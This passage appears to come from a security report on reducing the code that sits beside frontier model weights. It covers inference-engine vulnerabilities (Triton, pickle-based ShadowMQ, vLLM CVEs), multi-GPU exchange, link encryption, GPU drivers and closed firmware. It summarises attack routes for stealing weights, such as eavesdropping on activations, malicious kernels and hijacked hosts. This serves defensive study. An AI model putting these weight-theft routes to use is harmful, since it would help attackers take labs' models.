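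Writing such servers has since become a standard test for coding models. *ServerBench* (2026) gives 11 models eight hours to write each server and compares the results with vLLM and SGLang.

### Where the flaws have been

If a small engine can be fast, a defender also wants to know whether the code it leaves out is the dangerous part. The known flaws are partial evidence, though researchers look hardest at popular features.

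In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that could potentially let an outsider without an account take over the server. Wiz listed theft of the model among the likely consequences. The Python backend, one of several components that let Triton run models from different frameworks, revealed an internal name in an error message. An optional feature that let clients exchange data with the server through shared memory didn't check whether the memory belonged to the client. A server for one model could do without both this feature and the Python backend. NVIDIA fixed the flaws before Wiz published them.

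Other flaws have been in code that passes messages between an engine's own processes. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a second Triton flaw, in which a malformed message could overwrite nearby memory. A small server may need some of this message-passing code, because engines usually use several processes to control several GPUs.

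The more widespread example is ShadowMQ, Oligo Security's name for an unsafe pattern in several engines. The engines accepted network messages without checking who had sent them and decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code when decoded. Oligo first noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files between projects, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with "Adapted from vLLM". Most of the projects fixed the flaw, but Oligo described SGLang's fixes as incomplete.

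A minimal engine can still have this problem. According to Mintlify's *Mini-SGLang*, the small engine's processes communicate through ZeroMQ, the messaging library that the vulnerable engines used. ZeroMQ isn't inherently unsafe, because a program can send messages through it in a plain data format that never runs code. Nano-vLLM sends pickled commands between its processes through shared memory on one machine. That is much safer than accepting them from a network, but a careful lab would probably still replace pickle. The fix needn't add much code, since Meta and Modular fixed their engines mainly by switching to a safer format.

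Several of vLLM's 2026 flaws were in code that a lab could leave out. One example is *CVE-2026-22778*, listed in NVD, NIST's public database of software flaws. vLLM's error message for an invalid image revealed a memory address, which an attacker could combine with a flaw in a third-party image decoder to run code on the server. A text-only server would have neither flaw because it wouldn't include the code for handling images.

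The others involved loading models from strangers. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes how vLLM could run code supplied with a model as the server started, before it received any requests. Developers fixed that, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* reports that two model files overrode the user's setting not to trust outside code. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, which seems to describe the same problem under another number, calls it an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) reported another flaw, in how vLLM loaded activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps inside a model), which appeared only when Python ran in a mode that skips some checks. A lab that builds its own model's code into the engine does not need to load code from a model repository.

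These are ordinary programming mistakes. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software related to language models and found no type of weakness unique to such software. The largest group of advisories involved programs that treated outside input as code or commands.

The core of an engine has flaws too. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sends overlapping requests to a server, varies their timing and checks for wrong answers, stalls and crashes. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, ten of which the engines' developers confirmed. The problems appeared only when the engine combined requests that were each valid on their own.

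In one case, a request reused out-of-date KV cache entries from another request, and the model gave a fluent but wrong answer. In another, a single client nearly stopped a vLLM server for everyone else. During 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of the other users' requests got a first token, and half of those waited at least 18.8 seconds for it, compared with a typical wait of 12 milliseconds before. In a third case, SGLang crashed when requests for different adapters arrived together.

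A minimal engine could drop adapters, but it would still need batching and a KV cache, so it could have bugs like the first two. The cases Zhao and colleagues describe in detail caused wrong answers and outages, but none gave an attacker the weights. The flaws that let outsiders run code, and so potentially reach the weights, were mostly in optional features or in careless communication between processes. On this limited evidence, removing features would help protect the weights more than the line count alone suggests.

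### How many lines a lab could keep

The sizes of the small engines give a rough estimate of how much code each group of additions needs. The table counts an engine's own Python code and excludes PyTorch, GPU kernels and everything below them.

| Group | What it contains | Estimated lines |
|---|---|---|
| Needed at scale | One model's forward pass, continuous batching, paged KV cache, sending tokens as they appear, cancelling requests | About 2,000 |
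| Useful | Prefix reuse, chunked prefill, overlapped scheduling, speculative decoding, separate prefill and decode machines, basic monitoring | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Removable from machines with weights | Other models and chips, adapters, image-file decoding, tool-call parsing, loading outside code, management interfaces | About 280,000 in SGLang |

The first estimate is nano-vLLM's 1,200 lines plus several hundred for handling live requests. Mini-SGLang fits most of the useful features into 5,000 lines but lacks speculative decoding and separate prefill machines, and the upper figure leaves room for both. The last row is what remains of SGLang's 300,000 lines. Even if the estimate for the useful features is too low by half, the needed and useful code would still be about a ninth of SGLang.

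A commercial lab can't easily drop image input or tool calls, because customers expect them, but it can move much of that work to a computer that has no weights. That computer would decode the image file and send the engine a grid of pixels in a fixed size and format. The part of the model that interprets the pixels has to stay with the weights, but it is mostly more matrix multiplication. A flaw in the image decoder would expose the customer's picture and perhaps other customers' requests, but an attacker would need another flaw to reach the weights.

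The code that handles tool calls is easy to move to the outside computer if it only has to recognize them in finished text. Some services also guarantee that the output follows a particular format, which means ruling out unsuitable tokens before the model chooses each one. Sending all the scores outside would use too much of the limited link's capacity. The outside computer could instead send in a list of permitted tokens, but it would have to do so before every token, which slows the answer. A lab that wants both the guarantee and full speed will have to keep the code that enforces the format next to the weights and review it.

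## Why a frontier model needs several GPUs, and what that adds

Simple-llm and ds4 can each run on one GPU only because their models fit in its memory. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so serving them also requires code that moves data between GPUs.

### How much memory a model takes

A model needs memory for its weights (the number of weights times the bytes per weight) and for the KV cache. A trillion weights at four bits (half a byte) each take 500 GB, not counting the KV cache. AMD's MI355X has 288 GB. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's new Rubin chip also has 288 GB, and AMD's newer MI455X has 432 GB.

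Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open model when it came out in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which each token uses 104 billion. At four bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB, but some parts of the model use more bits, and the published files total about 1.56 TB. 4o4-ai gives the file sizes of DeepSeek's two V4 models as 865 GB and 160 GB. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-weight model, in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The table shows how many GPUs each model's weights would fill. The sizes for Mistral Large 4 and K2-Horizon are calculated at four bits per weight.

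| Model | Weights | Size | MI355X (288 GB) | MI455X (432 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2 | 2 |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 188 GB | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 160 GB | 1 | 1 |

The KV cache needs space too. V4 Flash leaves 128 GB free on an MI355X. ds4 uses 26 KB per token for this model, so the free memory can hold 4.9 million tokens, or about 49 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. AMD advertises the MI355X for models of up to 520 billion weights, according to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains*. At four bits, those weights would take 260 GB and leave only 28 GB for the KV cache and everything else.

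K2-Horizon is probably the most capable model in the table that fits on one device. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model ranks first or second among the open-weight models compared on most coding and agentic benchmarks, but well behind the best closed models in expert-level science.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models. Kimi concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but their lead could come from better training as easily as from more weights. A closed model would fit on one MI455X at four bits only if it had fewer than 864 billion weights, and noticeably fewer if the GPU also had to hold a useful amount of cache. A defender should probably assume that the best closed models don't fit.

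A popular service would need thousands of GPUs even if the model fit on one, but each GPU could then hold a complete copy and answer requests without exchanging data with the others.

### Three ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism splits every table of weights across the GPUs. Each GPU calculates part of every weighted sum, and the GPUs then add their partial sums together. Engineers can arrange the slices so that each half of a layer, attention and feed-forward, needs only one such addition. All the GPUs work on the same token at once, so together they read the weights several times faster than a single GPU could.

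With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds several consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU. This needs much less communication. However, a single request uses only one GPU at a time, so the server has to keep several batches in the pipeline for the other GPUs to stay busy.

Mixture-of-experts models allow expert parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the experts. A token's list of numbers goes to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results come back. Engines often combine these methods, for instance by using one to split attention and another to split the experts.

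### All-reduce and all-to-all

The additions in tensor parallelism use a collective operation called all-reduce, which adds up lists held by all the GPUs and gives every GPU the total. Expert parallelism uses all-to-all, in which every GPU sends a different piece of its data to each of the others. With four GPUs, they work like this:

| GPU | Starts with | After all-reduce | After all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
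| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
| 2 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 |
| 3 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 |
| 4 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

A common way to do an all-reduce is to arrange the GPUs in a ring. GPU 1 sends its first number, 1, to GPU 2, which adds 10 and sends 11 to GPU 3. GPU 3 adds 100 and sends 111 to GPU 4, which adds 1,000 to get the total, 1,111. Three more sends carry the total to the other GPUs. The GPUs sum and share the other three columns in the same way at the same time, starting each column at a different GPU so that every link is in use at every step.

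With N GPUs and a list of S bytes, each GPU sends one piece of S/N bytes in each of 2(N − 1) steps:

data sent per GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × S

With four GPUs, that is 1.5 times the size of the list, and with eight it is 1.75 times. It stays below twice the list's size however many GPUs there are, which makes the ring a good choice for large messages.

### How often the GPUs have to communicate

Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so tensor parallelism with two all-reduces per layer would need 186 all-reduces for every token a user receives. Each one adds up lists of 7,168 numbers, and each list takes about 14 KB at two bytes per number. On eight GPUs using a ring, each GPU would send 25 KB per all-reduce, or about 4.7 MB per token. Batching doesn't change the number of all-reduces per step, but it makes each one larger. For 200 users, each list grows from 14 KB to 2.9 MB.

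Expert parallelism would need about as many exchanges, because 92 of the layers have experts, and each of those layers needs one all-to-all to send tokens to the experts and another to return the results. A pipeline of eight GPUs would need only seven hand-offs per token.

Links this fast carry a few megabytes so quickly that, with one user, the delay before each message arrives matters more. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 3.7 microseconds for a short write from one B200 GPU to another. A ring of eight GPUs takes 14 steps per all-reduce, so a token would need 2,604 sends in sequence, taking about 9.6 milliseconds. If every GPU instead sent its whole list directly to the other seven, each all-reduce would take one step. Each GPU would send 100 KB per all-reduce instead of 25 KB, but the delays would total only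 0.7 milliseconds per token.

In measurements of real engines, communication also takes a noticeable share of the time. *TokenWeave* (mohakchugh.is-a.dev) reports that all-reduce takes roughly 9 to 23% of total latency for a 70-billion-weight model on eight GPUs.

### Replacing the library with a fixed exchange

Most AI software uses a general communication library for these operations. NVIDIA's is called NCCL, and it also has to work across networks of thousands of machines. A server that fits in one rack can use something much simpler if its GPUs can write directly to each other's memory. The direct all-reduce goes like this:

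1. At startup, every GPU sets aside a buffer and tells the others its address.
2. When a GPU finishes its partial sums, it writes them into the other GPUs' buffers.
3. It then sets a flag in each of those GPUs' memory.
4. It waits until all the other GPUs have set their flags.
5. It adds up the lists in its own buffer.

There are no connections to negotiate or routes to choose, and the number of GPUs never changes. The hardest part is making sure a flag doesn't become visible before the data it marks as ready. If it does, a GPU may add up old numbers and the model will give a wrong answer without crashing.

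Production engines already do something similar. Asad and Grunseid ran SGLang on eight B200s with a custom all-reduce, which worked over encrypted links without falling back to the NCCL library. SGLang hasn't necessarily dropped NCCL, since NVIDIA still lists it among the installed software in its own SGLang tests.

The direct all-reduce and its startup code would take roughly a few hundred lines. A practical server would also need a version for large messages, because the direct method sends too much data when the prompt is long. If the server spreads experts across GPUs, it would need an all-to-all as well. Together, these might take 500 to 2,000 lines, which would at most about double the length of a minimal engine.

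It can also avoid some of the code that passes messages between processes, which contained one of the Triton flaws. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025) describes a single program with one thread for each GPU. This design ran at full speed in the Stanford group's experiments and made memory easier to manage.

Short code can still be hard to write. In June 2026, Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* reported that the best AI model solved less than a third of 87 problems on replacing PyTorch and NCCL code with fast multi-GPU kernels. A few of the generated kernels beat anything publicly available.

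Larger racks make a fixed exchange more useful. AMD's Helios design connects 72 MI455X chips with 31 TB of memory in total, enough for nearly 20 copies of Kimi K3. Hazy Research's *ParallelKittens* (2025) mentions NVIDIA's plan for a single system of 576 GPUs by 2027. It also notes that NVIDIA's newer switches can do calculations, which could take some of this work off the GPUs but would make the switches part of the trusted code base.

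### One kernel for the whole forward pass

Some programmers have gone further and put the communication and all the arithmetic into a single GPU kernel, called a megakernel. Their first aim was speed. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025) found that vLLM and SGLang used at most half of an H100's memory bandwidth when running a one-billion-weight Llama model for one user. They launched about a hundred kernels per forward pass, and the GPU did no useful work while each one started and finished.

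A megakernel starts once and stays running. A GPU contains a hundred or more small processors, and each runs an interpreter that works through a list of tasks, such as multiplying one block of a table. When a task finishes, it increases a counter in memory. Tasks that need its result wait until the counter is high enough, so a processor can start its next task without waiting for all the other processors to finish.

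In *We Bought the Whole GPU*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) extended this to Llama-70B on eight H100s. At 16 bits, the model's weights take 140 GB, more than one H100 can hold. Their megakernel has only nine kinds of task, three of which also send data to other GPUs. Some threads send data while others start the next calculation, which hides much of the delay. They also replaced one of the exchanges after attention with an all-to-all, which cut network traffic at that point eightfold. This change added 9 GB of weights to every GPU and reduced the maximum batch size by about 15%.

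With the megakernel, Spector and colleagues' engine finished 65,536 prompts more than 22% faster than SGLang. It handles batches of any size, a paged KV cache, and prefill and decode together. But they warn that it is research code, sensitive to compiler versions and GPU setup, and that they won't support it.

Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a more finished version for one GPU, a server that runs a 30-billion-weight model with continuous batching, a paged cache and tool calls. For a single user on an H100, it generates 292 tokens per second, compared with vLLM's 185. Its megakernel is a single file of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, with 16 kinds of task, which suggests thousands of lines rather than tens of thousands.

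Cohere found the counters the hardest part. A counter releases a waiting task once enough threads have arrived, without checking which ones, so a single miscount can freeze the GPU much later. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) presents a tool that checks a task schedule before the kernel runs, both for such freezes and for tasks that read data too early. *Mirage Persistent Kernel* (2025) presents a compiler that automatically turns multi-GPU inference into a megakernel. This avoids writing the kernel by hand but adds the compiler to the trusted code base, and according to *AutoMegaKernel*, the compiler has no comparable check.

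A megakernel is attractive to a defender because it replaces several libraries with code that one team can read from beginning to end. It is also close to the single fused kernel that the SL5 Standard describes. But in Cohere's design the host computer writes the task list, so in a secure version the GPU would have to reject any list that the lab hadn't signed.

### What crosses the links

The weights normally cross a link only when the server loads them. After that, the links between GPUs carry activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. An eavesdropper may be able to work out what a customer wrote from the activations, which also reveal something about the weights. With tensor parallelism, the eavesdropper sees the input and output of each half of a layer. If that half were just a matrix multiplication with 7,168 inputs, recording 7,168 independent examples would be enough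 to calculate every weight in it. The nonlinear steps make the real problem much harder, but these recordings would still be far more useful to a thief than the model's answers.

NVIDIA's previous generation of GPUs, Hopper, left this traffic unencrypted even in the mode for protecting several GPUs together, according to release notes quoted in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. A reply in the same thread confirms that an attacker with physical access could read the data and calls this an explicit trade of security for performance. The attacker would need an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for someone to notice. These obstacles would stop most criminals, but probably not an operation with a billion dollars and access to the hardware.

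NVIDIA's newer chips encrypt the links between GPUs. Blackwell does this for up to eight GPUs, and StorageReview reports that its successor, Vera Rubin, does it for a whole rack of 72. With good settings, encryption reduces output only modestly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a loss of 1 to 7.5% with a 397-billion-weight model. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% for a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss rose to 30 to 40% with badly configured software or with long prompts and short answers.

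Encryption slows small messages the most. It raised the delay for a short write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. With encryption, the 186 direct all-reduces for Kimi K3 would take 2.7 milliseconds per token instead of 0.7, and the ring would take 38 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption added essentially no overhead to pipeline parallelism, because the GPUs rarely communicate.

Encryption doesn't help if an attacker controls one of the GPUs. A malicious kernel can read every slice of the model if the GPUs can address all of each other's memory, whereas on separate machines it can read only the slice on its own chip. An engine could prevent this by sharing only the exchange buffers and keeping the weights private to each GPU, but it relies on the driver to enforce that.

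### What staying on one device would cost

A lab could avoid the links by keeping the weights in the host computer's memory and fetching them as the GPU needs them, but this would be very slow for Kimi K3. Each expert has three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, and a token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers. That is about 49 billion weights per token, or 24 GB at four bits. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the host to a B200 at 51.6 GB per second, so fetching the experts would take about half a second per token. With encryption, the transfers ran at 3.5 GB per second, which would raise the time to about seven seconds per token.

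Batching wouldn't make this design practical. If experts were assigned at random, 200 users' tokens would together need about 97% of them. The GPU would have to fetch 1.3 TB for every step, which takes 26 seconds even without encryption, so the whole server would produce about eight tokens per second.

More compression is a better option for models that are slightly too big. At the 2.3 bits per weight that antirez used for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Large 4 would take 288 GB and leave 144 GB free on an MI455X. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 49 billion active weights, so the GPU would read about 14 GB per token for a single user and speed wouldn't be a problem. The risk is a loss of quality, since one developer's success with DeepSeek V4 Flash is weak evidence that Mistral Large 4 would compress as well. Kimi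 K3 would still be too big, at about 800 GB.

When a model needs several GPUs, using as few as possible can reduce output only slightly. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, with 32 simultaneous requests, four B200s produced 94% as much output as eight. Two separate four-GPU servers, each handling 32 requests, would therefore produce nearly twice as much as one eight-GPU server handling 32, and each would have fewer links to protect.

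For a model the size of Kimi K3, the simplest arrangement may be a pipeline of four MI455Xs. Together they have 1,728 GB of memory, which leaves about 170 GB for the cache after the weights are loaded. Generating a token requires reading about 52 GB of weights, which takes 2.2 milliseconds at the chip's advertised 23.3 TB per second. The three hand-offs between GPUs would add less than 0.05 milliseconds, even with the delay measured for encrypted transfers on B200s. In theory, one user could get more than 400 tokens per second from a server whose only communication code passes a list of numbers to the next GPU. Real speeds would be lower, and a busy service would have to divide its users into four batches, so each reading of the weights would serve fewer users.

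## GPU drivers and firmware beneath the inference program

Even a server that only passes lists of numbers from one GPU to the next needs a library, a driver and several programs that run inside each GPU to start a calculation. Together these contain far more code than a small inference engine.

### How a program starts work on a GPU

On an NVIDIA H100, launching a GPU kernel depends on six steps, and the first two happen before the inference engine even starts:

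1. When the machine starts, NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the operating system, hands firmware to a security processor on the GPU. That processor checks NVIDIA's signature.
2. The firmware starts running on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that sets up the GPU and manages its resources.
3. The inference engine loads CUDA's user-space library, which runs inside the engine's own process. When the library needs GPU memory or a queue for commands, it asks the driver, and the driver sends requests to the GSP.
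4. To launch a kernel, the library writes a list of commands that includes the kernel's arguments and the number of threads. In Mesa's *Hardware docs*, which describe the format for an open-source graphics driver, each command is a "method" with some data.
5. The library puts the list's address in the queue and notifies the GPU.
6. The GPU fetches the list, runs the kernel and writes a value to memory to signal that it has finished.

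The last three steps normally bypass both the driver and the GSP. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) added monitoring code to NVIDIA's driver and ran CUDA programs, but this code could not detect the launches because CUDA's own library handles them.

This makes launches fast, but it also means the driver can't stop a hijacked engine from launching a harmful kernel. The SL5 Standard's attested task sequences would therefore need a check inside the GPU, which only the chip maker can add.

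### More than a million lines of driver

In 2022, NVIDIA published the source code of its kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system. *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* (2025) puts them at over 935,000 lines, but its numbers are unreliable. It lists one file, nv.c, at 159,862 lines, but the whole module containing that file at only 38,762. Debian's *File* page for an earlier release shows nv.c with 6,205 lines and 158,585 bytes, so the 159,862 figure is almost certainly a count of bytes.

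An automatic count on Debian's *Folder* page, which is more trustworthy, lists 1,149,014 lines of C and 23,369 of C++ in release 555.58.02, or about 1.17 million in total.

Much of this code defines values such as register addresses and message formats, rather than logic that a reviewer would have to follow step by step. In the folder of shared code, 1,156 of the 1,391 files are headers, which mostly contain such definitions. Neither line count separates the definitions from the rest. They are easier to review than logic, though a wrong address can still do damage.

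A lab could also remove features it doesn't use. The modules contain code for nine generations of GPU, and a server needs only one. Servers also have no screens, so they don't need the display code. According to the analysis, more than 85,000 lines are for setting display modes, and the C++ code is there for DisplayPort, a standard for connecting monitors. The display-mode and C++ code together come to about 108,000 lines, or 9% of Debian's total.

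AMD's driver is even bigger. *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* (2026) gives it 5.2 million lines of code in Linux 7.0, plus comments and blank lines, making it about 15% of the kernel. Most of its recent growth came from automatically generated headers describing each chip, so its line count is a poor measure of how much logic it contains, and comparing it with NVIDIA's would mean little.

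### The closed parts

CUDA's user-space library has no public line count. When NVIDIA open-sourced its kernel modules, it said the change did not affect user-mode components such as CUDA.

The firmware is closed too, so customers can't read its source. In 2023 NVIDIA added 62 MB of GSP firmware for three generations of GPU to Linux's firmware collection, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. By comparison, sectorllm runs a very small language model with 1,356 bytes of machine code. The firmware is so large because NVIDIA split its resource manager, the core of the driver, between the main processor and the GSP, so part of what people would normally call the driver runs inside the GPU.

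Customers can't change the firmware either. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, part of the documentation for a newer Linux driver, describes the check in the first step above. The driver sends the security processor the address of the first piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature, and the processor starts the firmware only if they match. This protects against intruders installing altered firmware, but it also prevents a lab from installing a version without the unneeded features.

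The interface between the driver and the GSP firmware isn't stable, so a new driver comes with new firmware. A lab that updates the driver to fix a flaw also has to accept a new version of the firmware, which is tens of megabytes of code that the lab can't inspect.

### Nova, a smaller driver for the same firmware

Nova is a new Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, written in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. Nova's core grew from 286 lines of code in May 2025 to 6,872 in December, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* (2025). NVIDIA's modules are about 170 times that size.

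According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* page, Nova's design can be simple because the GSP firmware on newer GPUs handles most of the hardware details, and the driver sends it requests. The older open-source driver, Nouveau, had to deal with those details itself, and its developers had worked them out by reverse engineering.

Nova was smaller than NVIDIA's own modules mainly because it wasn't finished. The firmware doesn't explain the difference, because NVIDIA's modules use GSP firmware too. In December, Nova could start the GSP on two generations of GPU, but it couldn't yet let programs run calculations. Its developers are aiming for all the features of NVIDIA's open driver, so it will grow a lot. In June 2026, *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* (Larabel, 2026) still described it as taking shape.

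Nova also shows how much a small driver depends on the firmware below it. *[PATCH v6 0/7] gpu* (2026), a set of changes that Nova's developers proposed in May, explains that the driver must shut the GSP down properly when it stops, because otherwise the GSP may keep accessing memory that the operating system has given to something else. Resetting the GPU isn't a practical alternative, partly because a firmware bug sometimes leaves Blackwell cards unusable until the machine reboots. The bug is in firmware stored on the cards, so reviewing every line of Nova would not have revealed it.

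### Driving a GPU without a kernel driver

Tinygrad can run two generations of AMD's consumer GPUs without AMD's kernel driver. Its *AM Driver* page describes a driver called AM that runs inside the tinygrad program. The user first unloads AMD's driver, and AM then sets up the card.

An ordinary driver has to let several programs share a GPU, which means giving each its own memory and scheduling their work. AM avoids most of this by assuming that one program has the GPU to itself. It creates one compute queue and one queue for copying data, and attaches the compute queue directly to the part of the GPU that processes commands, bypassing AMD's usual scheduler. All the GPUs share a single address space.

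By Hotz's December 2025 count, AMD's driver has about 275 times as many lines as all of tinygrad, including AM. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because his count leaves out generated code and AMD's total includes a lot of it. AMD's driver also supports displays and far more chips.

AM lacks the isolation between programs that the usual driver provides. This may not matter much for a server that runs only one model. Batching already puts every customer's requests in the same program, so isolating programs wouldn't protect customers from each other.

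The loss of isolation inside the server is more serious. An engine relies on the driver to stop malicious kernels on one GPU from reading the weights on another, and AM lacks the separate address spaces needed to do that.

Another problem is that AM's documentation lists a system without an IOMMU as an optional requirement, needed for its copy queue and for transfers between GPUs. An IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the computer's memory a device can access, so without one, a hijacked GPU could read or overwrite the operating system's memory. A lab that used AM to remove several million lines of driver code would probably want to solve this before putting valuable weights on the machine.

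AM is also limited to 512 GB of address space because its page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, have only three levels. That is enough for consumer cards but only about a third of what Kimi K3's weights need. Adding a fourth level would fix this with little extra code.

AM removes the kernel driver but still loads AMD's closed firmware onto the chip. Its NVIDIA counterpart also keeps the firmware. tinygrad's *Runtimes* page lists an "NV" option for NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada GPUs, separate from its CUDA option. With NV, tinygrad writes the GPU's commands itself instead of relying on CUDA's closed library. The page doesn't list Hopper or Blackwell, the generations that frontier labs would be more likely to use for serving.

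These drivers also weaken one reason for having a large operating system. Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a secure server would ideally have no operating system kernel, but needs one for the GPU driver. With AM, the operating system mainly has to give the program access to the card and some memory. A much smaller system than Linux could do that, although it would also need code for the network and storage.

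### Protection that adds complexity

NVIDIA's confidential computing keeps the driver and CUDA but runs them inside a protected virtual machine. Gu and colleagues examined how this works on an H100.

They combined several methods because so much of the system is closed. They added monitoring code to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, substituted modified libraries to observe the closed parts indirectly, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. From this they worked out what four kinds of component inside the GPU do:

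| Component | Main job in confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Checks the GSP's firmware and starts it |
| GSP | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| SEC2, another security processor | Proves the GPU's identity, checks signed commands and has sensitive memory erased |
| Copy engines | Encrypt data leaving protected memory and decrypt data coming in |

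Some of these roles are inferred. For example, NVIDIA has given conflicting accounts, in its patents and in one of its talks, of which processor proves the GPU's identity. Gu and colleagues point out that the discrepancy doesn't affect security, because the owner has to trust both processors.

Researchers tested the firewall that keeps the host away from the GPU's control registers. They read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in total. With the firewall off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it on. The firewall works, but NVIDIA hasn't publicly documented what all of the remaining registers do.

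Finally, they studied six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of most messages, but on three of the routes some of the information used to coordinate the work was unprotected. An attacker who controls the host could watch this activity and might in some cases interfere with its order. Two other routes revealed only minor details, such as the size of a transfer.

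The sixth route, CUDA's own, matters most for weight theft because it carries the model's weights. It is also the route Gu and colleagues could check least. The library is closed, so they couldn't tell whether the route was secure. They expect NVIDIA to encrypt the weights there, but this is an inference about what the design requires.

They don't report extracting any weights, and they told NVIDIA about the problems. They tested one GPU with two driver versions that are no longer current, so NVIDIA may have since fixed some of the problems.

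According to the paper, NVIDIA wanted existing programs to run unchanged, so it added protection to many older mechanisms, each with its own way of moving data. The driver and the GPU need 44 separate keys to protect these transfers. The protection shuts out the host's operating system, but the virtual machine still contains its own operating system, NVIDIA's driver and CUDA. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine can get around the protection.

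It also makes the driver harder to replace. A small driver would have to negotiate the keys and protect all the routes it used. The usual attestation check looks up reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver version. NVIDIA wouldn't have any for a lab's own driver, so the lab would have to write its own check and get its key management system to accept it. For now, a lab probably has to choose between NVIDIA's protection and a small driver.

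### Chips with the weights built in

A chip maker could remove most of these layers by building a model's weights into the silicon. The computer would send tokens to the chip and get tokens back. The chip wouldn't need GPU kernels or a compiler, and if the designers included no circuit for reading the weights out, no software flaw could leak them directly.

Gloria Z considers this idea as a way to verify what AI chips are doing and thinks it is unlikely to meet the industry's needs. Such a chip would need special manufacturing and could do very little else. Labs release new models often and need to move computing power between models as demand changes.

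Size is another difficulty for frontier models. A trillion weights at four bits each take up 4 trillion bits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so at one transistor per bit, the weights alone would fill 50 chips of that size. Denser storage would reduce the number of chips, but they would still have to exchange data.

Fixing the weights in silicon would also create new ways to steal them. The lab would have to send a factory design files containing the weights, so the design software and the factory's computers would become part of the trusted code base. Someone who stole a chip could try to read the weights with a microscope. If the lab is worried about states getting into the factory, fixing the weights in silicon could be worse than trusting a driver.

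A less extreme design would fix the sequence of operations but allow the weights to be replaced. It could still do without a compiler and most of the driver, and a lab could load a new model with the same architecture. It would need some firmware to load and decrypt the weights, but much less than a GPU needs to run arbitrary programs.

### What a lab can remove by itself

With the chips that labs buy today, the limit on what they can remove is the boundary of the GPU:

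| Layer | Size | Source code | Who can shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA's user-space library | Unknown | Closed | The lab, by replacing it |
| NVIDIA's kernel modules | About 1.17 million lines | Open | The lab, by trimming or replacing them |
| GSP firmware | 62 MB for three generations | Closed | NVIDIA |
| Firmware on the other security processors | Unknown | Closed | NVIDIA |

Judging by Nova and tinygrad, a library and driver for one type of GPU might take 10,000 to 30,000 lines, not counting generated register definitions. The estimate is rough because Nova can't yet replace NVIDIA's driver for this work and tinygrad's AM omits protections that a lab would want. Even so, a team could review that much code, whereas reviewing 1.17 million lines would be very hard.

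A lab cannot shrink the firmware on its own. It could ask NVIDIA for the source code, or for a signed version with fewer features, and might get it if its order were large enough. Google and Apple have more control because they design their own AI chips. Any other lab has to trust the firmware as it comes, or rely on a barrier outside the machine in case the firmware fails.

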